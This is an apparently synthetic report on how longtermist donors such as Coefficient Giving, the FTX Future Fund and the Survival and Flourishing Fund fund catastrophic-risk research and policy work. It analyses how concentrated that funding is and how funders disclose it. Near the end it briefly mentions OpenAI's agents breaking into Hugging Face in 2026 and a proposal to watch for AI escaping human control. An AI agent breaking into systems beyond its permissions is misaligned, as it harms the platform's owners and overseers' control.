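# Critiques of longtermist funding and influence over government catastrophic-risk agendas

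## Longtermist donors and the routes from their money to governments

A few wealthy donors pay for a large part of the research, training and advocacy aimed at getting governments to prepare for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that people can no longer control. Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a charitable and philosophical movement, and to longtermism, a moral view that many of its members hold. Critics, including left-wing academics and Republican senators, say this money gives a handful of people too much influence over which dangers governments take seriously.

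Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The typical question was how many lives a dollar could save. Longtermism is the further claim that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Many effective altruists don't accept this claim, or don't act on it, and give their tenth to malaria charities.

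This debate often involves two kinds of risk that people confuse. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* page gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as through a worldwide tyranny that never ended. A plague that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. Someone who cares only about people now alive would consider extinction about eight times as bad as that plague. A longtermist would consider it vastly worse, because it also prevents all later generations from existing.

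### Why a longtermist would pay for policy work

A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people saves a thousand lives in expectation, which is a lot for a modest grant. If the catastrophe is extinction and the count includes everyone who would have been born afterwards, even a minute cut in the risk looks worth a great deal of money. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest of these donors, offered a version of this reasoning when Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked him how its philosophy differed from that of the Gates Foundation. He said Coefficient Giving's early interest in AI rested on a low probability of a really big outcome.

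Nobody can measure the one-in-a-million figure, and Coefficient Giving has been fairly open about this. In a passage reproduced on Grantable's *Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking* page, Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's name until 2025) explained that its global health staff put more weight on evidence and track record, while its catastrophic-risk staff tend to work where both are thin. Coefficient Giving (2025) similarly said that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is less helpful for bioterrorism, so staff rely more on comparing options qualitatively and ranking them. Its grant decisions in these areas therefore depend heavily on the judgement of a fairly small number of grantmakers.

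One reason for donors to spend money on influencing governments, rather than on laboratories or bunkers, is that governments license dangerous research, stockpile vaccines, negotiate arms treaties and can force companies to act. Governments also have far more money than any donor, so a grant that pays three people to argue for a pandemic budget may, if they succeed, lead to public spending worth many times the grant.

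Coefficient justifies its funding by pointing to gaps that markets and governments leave. Some beneficiaries, such as poor people abroad and farmed animals, have neither buying power nor votes, and the same is true of people not yet born. Companies competing to build AI or biotechnology collect the rewards quickly, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on others, so they spend too little on safety. Berger told Smith that governments now have AI safety institutes but struggle to keep their staff, and that philanthropy can build up expertise before the state is ready to regulate.

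None of this strictly requires longtermism. A person who fears dying in a pandemic ten years from now has reason enough to want better preparation, and many people who work on these risks argue in those terms. "Longtermist money" is therefore a loose label that fits some donors, and some parts of a single donor's budget, better than others.

### The donors

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana, and was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. In 2011, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded Good Ventures to give away most of their wealth. In *Our Story*, they credited a conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with setting their direction. Karnofsky told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and that iodised salt easily prevents it, and they wondered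 how many other problems were like that.

By 2014, when The Washington Post profiled Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple had already narrowed their interests to four areas: US policy, global catastrophic risks, international aid and science.

Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. A separate organisation, which Tuna chairs, does the research and chooses the grants. It started as a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). The phrase "Open Philanthropy recommended a grant", common in the literature, therefore means that Open Philanthropy picked the recipient and, in most cases, Good Ventures paid.

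Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its article *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says it had worked for most of its history as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and that the old name no longer suited an organisation that wanted many donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that donors other than Good Ventures supplied over $200 million of the money it directed in 2025. The total that year was over $1 billion, so most of the money still came from the couple who fund Good Ventures.

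By September 2026 the organisation had given away about $7 billion, by Smith's count, and was on track to give $2 billion that year. Much of this money goes to causes outside the subject of this report, such as vaccines, mosquito nets and campaigns against factory farming, and few of the critics object to that spending. In July 2026 the organisation raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommended health programmes to $1 billion for the year (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Four months later it committed another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, bringing the total to $4.5 billion over three years (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026).

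Catastrophic-risk funding is also growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund, put Coefficient's 2026 allocation to catastrophic risks at $1 billion. In the May 2026 recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient grantmaker gave roughly the same figure for AI grants alone.

These numbers don't fit together neatly. A billion for GiveWell and a billion for catastrophic risks already make up the whole $2 billion, with nothing left for animal welfare, housing or science. Some of them must be rounded, or must count money promised rather than money paid. (By the end of November, Reid reported, Coefficient had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommended grants for the year, a long way short of the billion.)

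The 2025 figures are firmer. Coefficient's AI fund made 189 grants worth $324.3 million, by Manifund's tally, and its fund for cross-cutting work on catastrophic risks, which also supports the effective altruism movement, made 43 worth $85 million. Together the two funds made up about two-fifths of Coefficient's giving that year, and biosecurity grants would add to that share. A copy of the biosecurity fund's page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026 gives a total of just over $260 million for the fund's whole history, less than the AI fund gave in 2025 alone.

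The other donors are smaller. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, began making longtermist grants in February 2022 and talked of giving up to $1 billion that year. It ended in November 2022, when his exchange, FTX, collapsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn since 2019, has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants, mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. Moskovitz joined it as a second funder in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, founded by the barrister Natalie Cargill in 2018, advises rich donors on where to give. It directed over $75 million in 2025 and runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs who pledge part of the proceeds from selling their companies, runs a fund for global catastrophic risks alongside its work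 on health and climate.

### How the money reaches officials

Universities and think tanks are the most traditional route. A donor pays for a centre's researchers, the researchers publish, and officials call on them for briefings and testimony at hearings. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grant list includes $450,000 for the Pandemic Center at Brown University. Some recipients combine research with advocacy, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that develops technology and policy proposals for biosecurity. It received $4 million over three years for general support, which it could spend as it saw fit.

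Paid fellows work closer to government decisions. A nonprofit recruits specialists and supports them for a year or two in a congressional office or federal agency, where they write memos and prepare hearings much as other staff do. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an Open Philanthropy grantee, runs the best-known programme, whose fellows work on AI and biotechnology.

Donors can also influence governments more slowly, by paying to train people who later take ordinary government jobs. Tuna told Stanford PACS that one of the three aims of Coefficient's AI safety work is to build a supply of people for AI safety and governance, including in government. The clearest case is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was a student side project when Open Philanthropy first funded it, with a $250,000 grant, in 2019. It now takes cohorts of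 around 100 people several times a year, and Berger wrote in his letter that its alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some government institutes. Because no donor pays these people once they are in government, the influence is harder to call improper and harder to trace.

Advocacy groups ask for things directly. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, $2.32 million over two years, to Global Shield, which presses governments to adopt policies against global catastrophic risks of every kind. The purpose appears in a one-line summary on the page for Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop*, while the grant list files the same money under risks from advanced AI. (Anyone who adds up spending by category should bear that in mind.)

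Under US tax law, private foundations pay a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying, ordinary charities may lobby within limits, and social welfare organisations may lobby without limit. Large donors therefore often keep a separate body for political work, as Open Philanthropy did with its Action Fund. Coefficient Giving has also hired its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney, who co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Coefficient announced that his remit covers US AI policy and government relations.

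Election spending is the most direct route. In 2022 Bankman-Fried funded Protect Our Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates) that said it backed candidates who would prevent the next pandemic. It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer who had worked on AI policy and pandemic preparedness, in a Democratic primary in Oregon, which he lost.

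Occasionally the money goes directly into a public programme. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million. Manifund reported that the project's backers include a small AI safety fund as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

### The critics and their argument

Critics of this influence object for different reasons. AI-ethics researchers such as Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. Some scholars of existential risk, such as Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, share the donors' fear of catastrophe but object that a narrow set of funders and ideas governs how the field studies it. Groups that track conflicts of interest in public office worry less about which risks get attention than about outsiders paying the people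 who advise officials. Republican legislators such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas suspect a left-leaning network of using nonprofits to press for heavy regulation. Industry figures such as the investor Marc Andreessen say that the dangers are overstated and that the resulting rules would hold back American companies. Trump administration officials have turned that complaint into attacks on effective altruism by name.

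Under these differences lies a common argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. The money for work on catastrophic risks comes from few hands.
2. That money shapes what its recipients say.
3. Officials adopt what the recipients say.
4. Nobody accountable to the public chose this.

Longtermist donors' influence on governments depends on every step between their money and policy. If officials ignore the grantees, for instance, concentrated funding may be bad for the research field but has little effect on democracy.

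Grant records can largely show whether the money comes from a few donors. Its effect on what recipients say is much harder to establish, because donors fund people who already agree with them, so their views can match without anyone being told what to say. Even then, the debate may be unbalanced, since people with other views may have found no donor. Influence on officials is also hard to establish, because they hear from many sides and some worried about pandemics long before any donor-funded fellow joined their office.

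The donors hardly dispute that they are less accountable than governments or businesses. Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments must justify their decisions to voters and businesses must answer to shareholders, while philanthropy faces fewer such constraints, which she counted among its most underused advantages. Asked about giving that many people find weird, such as work on shrimp welfare, Berger told Smith that philanthropy suits causes with a strong ethical argument that would not win a majority vote. His argument is easier to accept for shrimp farming, which a donor can pay to improve without anyone's vote, than for efforts to change government policy, which binds everyone, including a majority who might have voted against it.

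## How concentrated the funding is, and what the FTX collapse showed

The critics' claim that money for catastrophic-risk work comes from a few donors is the easiest part of their case to check. It is true of AI safety on any reasonable count, but of only a narrow part of pandemic work. In nuclear policy, the donor whose exit alarmed people most was the MacArthur Foundation, a traditional American foundation with no roots in effective altruism.

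Funding concentration is how much of a field's money comes from one or a few sources. Donor dependence is how much an organisation needs a particular donor to continue its work. A field can have one dominant donor and still include an organisation that has twenty small donors and would be barely affected if the dominant one left. An organisation can also depend on a donor who provides little of the field's money.

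Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each source's percentage share. In an invented field where four donors supply 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the money, the index is 3,600 + 400 + 100 + 100 = 4,200. A field with a single donor would score 10,000, and one with a hundred equal donors would score 100. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized donors that would produce the same score, here about 2.4.

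Suppose the largest donor withdraws. If the field had $100 million a year, it has $40 million left. The remaining donors' shares become 50, 25 and 25 per cent, and the index falls to 3,750. The field looks less concentrated after losing most of its money, so the index should not be read as a measure of fragility. The loss also affects some groups more than others. A group that got 80 per cent of its budget from the departed donor has to replace that money or shrink to a fifth of its size, while a group that relied as heavily on the donor with the 20 per cent share keeps that funding.

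### AI safety and governance

The best running tally is Manifund's bulletin, which lists the main funders, what they gave in 2025 and what they seem likely to give in 2026. Its compiler calls many of the numbers best guesses. The shares and index scores below are calculated directly from these numbers.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | 72% | $1,000m | 54% |
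| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic (Switzerland) | $30m | 5% | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation (UK) | no figure | | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $64m | 3% |
| Smaller funders | $32m | 6% | $138m | 7% |
| Total | $566m | | $1,852m | |
| Herfindahl index | about 5,400 | | about 3,300 | |

In 2025, the field's funding was about as concentrated as if it had come from fewer than two equal donors. If the 2026 forecasts are right, that number will rise to about three.

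The 72 per cent share falls to 67 per cent if the $409 million excludes the $85 million from Coefficient's cross-cutting fund, which isn't only for AI. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* put Coefficient's 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million, which gives 69 per cent. The 2026 figure is less certain, because the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate and by 1 November the foundation had published no list of its AI grants. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's expected share goes back up to 62 per cent.

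Counting funders by name also hides some overlap. Moskovitz personally provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He also backs Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund among the smaller funders in the table. BlueDot Impact, another of the smaller funders, makes its own grants but received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. These overlaps change the totals by only a few points, but a grantee with four funders may have fewer than four independent sources of money.

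There is also an error in the other direction, because donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the money Coefficient directed in 2025, across all causes. If all of that had gone to AI, which is very unlikely, the share from Moskovitz and Tuna would have been about 37 per cent. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had earlier estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* (2025) that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety money.

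All these figures leave out governments and companies. AI companies don't publish comparable totals for their own safety teams, so nobody can compute a share of all spending. Some commitments are public, though. Manifund notes, for example, that Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety of AI agents. Spread evenly, that would lower Coefficient's expected 2026 share by about one percentage point. Counting company safety budgets might lower it much more, but a critic could fairly reply that a company's own safety team is no substitute for an outside adviser to a legislature.

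Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) conceded that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. It set this beside climate change, on which donors spent between $9 billion and $15 billion in 2023, by its estimate about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. (That implies an AI safety total of at least $450 million for 2024, which looks high next to the $168 million Coefficient says it committed that year. The true multiple may be larger.)

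There is less evidence on how much individual organisations depend on a single funder. Todd wrote that organisations able to get Good Ventures money often received 80 per cent of their funding from it, which he called "an extreme degree of centralisation". But he also named prominent groups that were getting nothing from Good Ventures at the time, including METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. METR was in no immediate trouble, and the Center for AI Safety was relying partly on Tallinn's fund.

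Groups outside the dominant donor's interests have a harder time raising money. In 2024 Good Ventures dropped a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual giving, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees it had caught by surprise. The work that Good Ventures would not fund included many right-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and organisations tied to the rationalist community, a network of writers and programmers that overlaps with effective altruism. Todd guessed that groups in the excluded categories could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in the field. From his experience recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. These are one insider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a small change in one donor's taste can make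 it about twice as hard to raise money for a whole line of work.

### Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness

Effective altruist donors provide a small share of all biosecurity funding. In *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a researcher under contract for Open Philanthropy estimated that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and containing disease outbreaks. Governments account for up to $100 billion of that, and the US government spent about $24 billion in 2023. Private philanthropy comes to about $1 billion, of which effective altruist donors supply about 4 per cent. The Wellcome Trust, at about $370 million, and the Gates Foundation, at about $330 million, each give many times more. The researcher spent no more than 40 hours on the estimates and thought them right to within a factor of two or three.

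Most of that billion goes to vaccines, disease surveillance and research into how pathogens make people ill. Longtermist donors worry most about engineered pandemics, and few others fund measures against them, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, installing germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and designing better protective equipment. The researcher estimated that this catastrophe-specific work receives no more than about 5 per cent of biosecurity philanthropy. If effective altruist donors supply 4 per cent of all biosecurity philanthropy and spend it all on this work, they provide at least four-fifths of its philanthropic funding.

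That calculation rests on two rough numbers, and the researcher was "not hugely confident" in the result. It also depends on how spending is labelled, since a vaccine platform that a government built for influenza would also help against an engineered virus. Still, Open Philanthropy had funded all the main policy institutes outside the movement that worked on the worst biological risks: the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A legislator who wanted advice specifically on engineered pandemics would have struggled to find an American institute with no tie to this donor.

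Coefficient's giving for biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. If other philanthropists' giving had stayed at about $1 billion, that last sum would be around 13 per cent of the combined total.

Most of the money for laboratory research on dangerous pathogens is public. *Living mapping review of global research funding for high-risk pathogens* covers grants that 47 funders announced between January 2020 and December 2025, excluding those for COVID-19. The US National Institutes of Health committed $3.1 billion, the vaccine funder CEPI $1.2 billion and the European Commission $976 million. Coefficient's biosecurity grants from the start of 2024 to about September 2026 total roughly $250 million, about a twelfth of the National Institutes of Health figure.

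### Nuclear risk

The MacArthur Foundation announced in 2021 that it would leave the nuclear field after a final three-year, $30 million round of grants. According to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, and MacArthur had averaged about $15 million of that between 2014 and 2020, or roughly a third. That share is well below Coefficient's in AI safety, but some organisations had few other large funders, and Toma expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" even though new money would cover most of the gap. Longview Philanthropy had said it would give about $10 million a year, nearly a quarter of the resulting total of $42 million.

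So a longtermist adviser gained influence in nuclear security because an older foundation had withdrawn. A longtermist fund, the Patient Philanthropy Fund at Founders Pledge, backed Toma's report, which urges donors to step in. Good Ventures has mostly not funded nuclear security because, Todd explained, it considers such work less cost-effective, on average, than work on AI.

The pattern has continued. In April 2025, the century-old Carnegie Corporation of New York joined Longview, Founders Pledge and a funder called PAX sapiens to offer $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). Nearly 500 projects applied, and twelve won a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview helped pay for ten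 of the twelve and Carnegie for eight. The announcement doesn't give each donor's share of the awards, but most of the projects Longview supported also had another funder.

The nine nuclear-armed states spent nearly $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, up 19 per cent in a year, according to a campaign group's count reported in AFP's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'* (2026). That is about 2,500 times the philanthropic total Toma gave. The two totals shouldn't be added together, because governments are buying weapons and the donors are mostly paying people to look for ways to avoid using them. A few foundations still supply most of the money for independent advice.

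### University research on existential risk

Academic existential-risk study is the smallest of these fields, and it may have begun as the most concentrated. In a footnote, Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, listed where its money came from. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, and Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency billionaire, later backed a $25 million programme there. Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute took money from Musk and more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy. (The Guardian gave £13.3 million for a single award in 2018, which is more; perhaps one figure counts money promised and the other money paid.)

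Cremer and Kemp also totalled what Open Philanthropy had given by 1 December 2021: $196 million on AI, $99 million on biosecurity and $37 million on other catastrophic risks. They presented these figures as an indication of where resources came from, but did not give total funding for comparison. They also noted that some of the AI money was unrelated to existential risk.

No regular tally seems to exist for university centres today, and the nearest current figures cover donors. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* shows that 86 per cent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant money went to AI and 7 per cent to biosecurity, so scholars who study catastrophe in general were competing for the rest. A generous donor also does not guarantee a centre's survival. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024 after years of conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had stopped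 it from hiring and raising funds.

### The FTX Future Fund

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was an unplanned test of what happens when a large donor vanishes in a week.

Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened on 28 February 2022. Nick Beckstead, a former Open Philanthropy programme officer, ran it with a handful of staff, and MacAskill advised them. They hoped to give money away quickly, with a target of at least $100 million in the first year. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund also gave over a hundred outside "regrantors" budgets to spend on their own judgement. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, and by September it had committed $160 million. That is about half of what Open Philanthropy had given, by Cremer and Kemp's count, to work on catastrophic risks up to December 2021.

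Some of this went to policy work. The fund promised $480,000 to the Institute for Progress, partly for work on pandemic prevention, and $400,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security institute, for ideas on international cooperation against biological threats.

FTX stopped customers' withdrawals on 8 November. Two days later the Future Fund's whole team resigned in a public letter. They said they could no longer pay out grants, would probably be unable to honor many existing commitments, and had serious questions about the honesty of the business that funded them. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

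Grantees with signed agreements but no payment had little hope of getting the money. Others had received part of a grant and had already hired staff expecting the rest. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, had received only a third of a $5 million grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. Guarding Against Pandemics, which had lobbied Congress to spend more on preparedness, lost its main backer and its director, Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel, at the same time.

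Grantees who had received all their money worried that they might have to return it. Under American bankruptcy law, the people who wind up a failed company can try to recover ordinary payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before bankruptcy, and transfers tainted by fraud from the previous two years, or longer under some state laws. A supplier can defend itself by showing that it gave something of equal value in return, but a charity usually can't because it gives its donors nothing in exchange. Many grantees therefore stopped spending money they already had.

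The fear was reasonable. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in late 2023 to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. FTX's estate went to court for records of the $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, chose to return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

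Open Philanthropy did most to fill the gap. It invited stranded grantees to apply, but paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much it could afford, then raised its standard for grants. Moskovitz's fortune, mostly in technology shares, had fallen sharply that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered fast-track grants. These efforts did not replace what the Future Fund had planned to give. The people it had drawn into the field were still there, so more people were competing for roughly the same amount of money as before the fund existed. After losing one of its two biggest donors, the field relied more on the other, Open Philanthropy.

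Time magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several effective altruist leaders about his conduct in 2018 and 2019, after a bitter split at his trading firm, Alameda Research. Critics took this as proof that the movement didn't want to scrutinize a donor who was about to fund so much of its work. Cremer wrote in Vox that effective altruists, who study risk, had neglected the risks in how their own institutions were run. The charity Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz, which found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known of the fraud. Rebecca Kagan, who had left the charity's board over its response to the collapse, still called in 2024 for an independent investigation of the movement's ties to Bankman-Fried.

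Both sides may be right, since the warnings were about Bankman-Fried's character and management, and people could know he was reckless without knowing he was taking customers' deposits. Professional investors with far more access also missed the fraud. Better vetting therefore probably would not have saved the grantees, although it might have spared the movement's reputation. Asking for grants up front, keeping a year's costs in reserve and refusing to hire against a promise would have helped whatever the reason for a donor's exit. These precautions matter even when the donor is honest. MacArthur gave its grantees three years' notice and a final $30 million when it left, and Toma still expected a brain drain.

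### Why one donor came to dominate

Defenders of the donors reply that nobody else was funding this work. Few groups naturally campaign to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and politicians get little credit for doing so. Some critics accept this, including Daniel Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University's Fletcher School and is sceptical of longtermism. He argued in 2024 that few interest groups work on existential risk, so anyone willing to spend money has an outsized influence on public debate and policy. He wanted other foundations to enter the field, because otherwise scholars would drift towards the billionaires and grow reluctant to contradict them.

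Effective altruists call a problem neglected when few others are working on it, and they treat this as a reason to give. This steers them towards fields where they will be the largest donor. When Smith asked Berger why Coefficient didn't spend more on American democracy, Berger answered that it was less neglected. Berger also said that organisations like Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory that Coefficient helped start, clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and he was probably right about Redwood.

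The neglectedness reply is a good answer to the charge that Moskovitz and Tuna crowded out other funders, because hardly anyone else was funding work on AI safety or engineered pandemics. It is a much weaker answer to critics who worry about the resulting dependence on one donor. A field that depends on one donor because everyone else was indifferent is just as exposed to that donor's mistakes as a field the donor deliberately captured.

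Coefficient seems to accept the point. In its 2025 article, it asked other philanthropists to fund AI safety, partly to correct its own blind spots. It admitted it had been slow to expand technical safety research and was glad that a smaller fund had moved earlier. It was advising more than 20 other donors on AI safety, and estimated that the grants it suggested to them were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

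Part of the reason is that the source of money matters in policy work. A conservative think tank gains from visibly conservative donors and a European one from European donors. Many leading grantees also want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source. Suppose a group will take at most half its money from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures would gladly give more. Every dollar from someone else then lets the group accept another dollar from Good Ventures. (With a limit of one-third, an outside dollar allows only 50 cents more.) Good Ventures therefore has a practical interest in attracting other donors. The limit protects the grantee from ruin if Good Ventures leaves, but it also means that outside donations let Good Ventures spend more in total.

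More donors don't necessarily mean more people deciding where the money goes, because other philanthropists may follow Coefficient's recommendations. In September 2026 Coefficient said that a typical grant now needed sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who had investigated it. This process is quick, and it relies heavily on two people's judgement.

Donors with their own advisers would do more, and some have appeared. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant, and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund based in Berlin. These donors also help reduce the field's dependence on American money. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for a body that would watch public sources for signs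 of AI escaping human control, points out that AI safety philanthropy comes mostly from the United States, with Britain second. A body that depended on that money would tend to see risks as its funders do, and could lose the money faster than an election can change a government. The proposal still recommends longtermist foundations as the main source of funds, with government support as a partial counterweight.

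### Money from the AI companies

Stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI may bring a much larger change. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that they would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, held by the OpenAI Foundation and by Anthropic's founders and employees. Giving away a tenth of that each year would amount to about $37 billion. Berger told Smith that this was equal to the giving of four or five Gates Foundations, though still less than a tenth of all American giving.

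Most of it would go to other causes, and the founders' pledges are not legally binding. But even a small fraction would far exceed the sums in the table above. Berger said he had basically no idea how much would come through Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. He also denied that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation".

If a hundred Anthropic employees each gave $10 million a year to AI safety, on top of the sums expected for 2026, Coefficient's share would fall from 54 to 35 per cent. The index would fall from about 3,300 to about 1,400, which is below the competition authorities' threshold, so by that measure the concentration problem would be close to solved.

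But the hundred fortunes would all consist of shares in one company. If the wealth of Anthropic's employees and the OpenAI Foundation counts as a single source, because both rise and fall with the same industry, that source supplies 44 per cent of the money and the index is about 3,200. Funding would then be almost as concentrated as before, but around a different source. This may overstate the concentration, since a hundred people can disagree about what to fund in a way that one foundation can't, but much depends on whom they ask for advice. The Coefficient recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a field in which only a tiny number of people can vet grants, which holds up most of the available capital, and suggests that one new grantmaker could move more than $30 million in a first year. If the hundred employees sent half their money through Coefficient,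 its staff would choose where 53 per cent of the field's money went, almost the same share as now.

The AI industry's interests can affect this funding, as its share prices do. Employees who grew rich from an AI company may prefer funding technical research to funding groups that want to halt the company's work, even if nobody asks them to. Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, is partly in the same position. Coefficient has addressed part of the problem by promising to donate, by default, any stakes it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants don't affect its own wealth.

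TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raised a further difficulty. Redwood, which is funded by Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If the next round of such funding comes from AI shares, a crash in those shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies when those companies were under the most strain. Donors can reduce this risk by selling their shares soon after a listing and moving the proceeds into other assets. Grantees who accept promises backed by unsold shares would face much the same risk as the Future Fund's grantees in 2022, whose grants depended on the value of FTX.

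## What funders and advocates disclose, and what they leave out

A legislator's aide who reads a think tank's memo on engineered pandemics can allow for the think tank's dependence on one donor only if she knows about it. Critics say she usually doesn't. The funders reply that they publish their grants and that anybody can look them up. Both can be right, because people use "disclosure" for four different things:

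1. The donor publishes the grant.
2. The recipient names the donor.
3. The recipient gives the amount, or the donor's share of its budget.
4. The adviser tells the official who paid for the advice at the moment of giving it (disclosure at the point of use).

Suppose a think tank gets $4 million of its $5 million annual budget from one foundation. The foundation's database lists a grant of $12 million over three years, and the think tank's website lists the foundation among fifteen supporters. Both entries are accurate, but neither page gives the think tank's budget, so an aide who has read both still doesn't know that the think tank would lose four-fifths of its income if the foundation stopped funding it. Most aides have presumably read neither page and won't know about the funding unless the think tank discloses it in its memos.

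### What the law requires

American private foundations, such as Good Ventures, must list every grant in a public tax return. Kavate (2024) points out in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?* that this information comes out a few years late and doesn't cover gifts the same donor makes through a company or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends gifts). Ordinary charities, which include most American think tanks, report their large donors to the tax authorities, but the public version of the form omits the names. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped California from collecting the same lists for its own use, ruling that this could deter people from giving.

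Organisations that employ lobbyists must register and report every quarter what they lobbied on and what they spent. They have to name an outside funder only if it helps plan or supervise the lobbying, so a foundation that gives general support but has no role in the lobbying doesn't appear. Witnesses before House committees must declare related government grants and payments from foreign governments, but not private donations.

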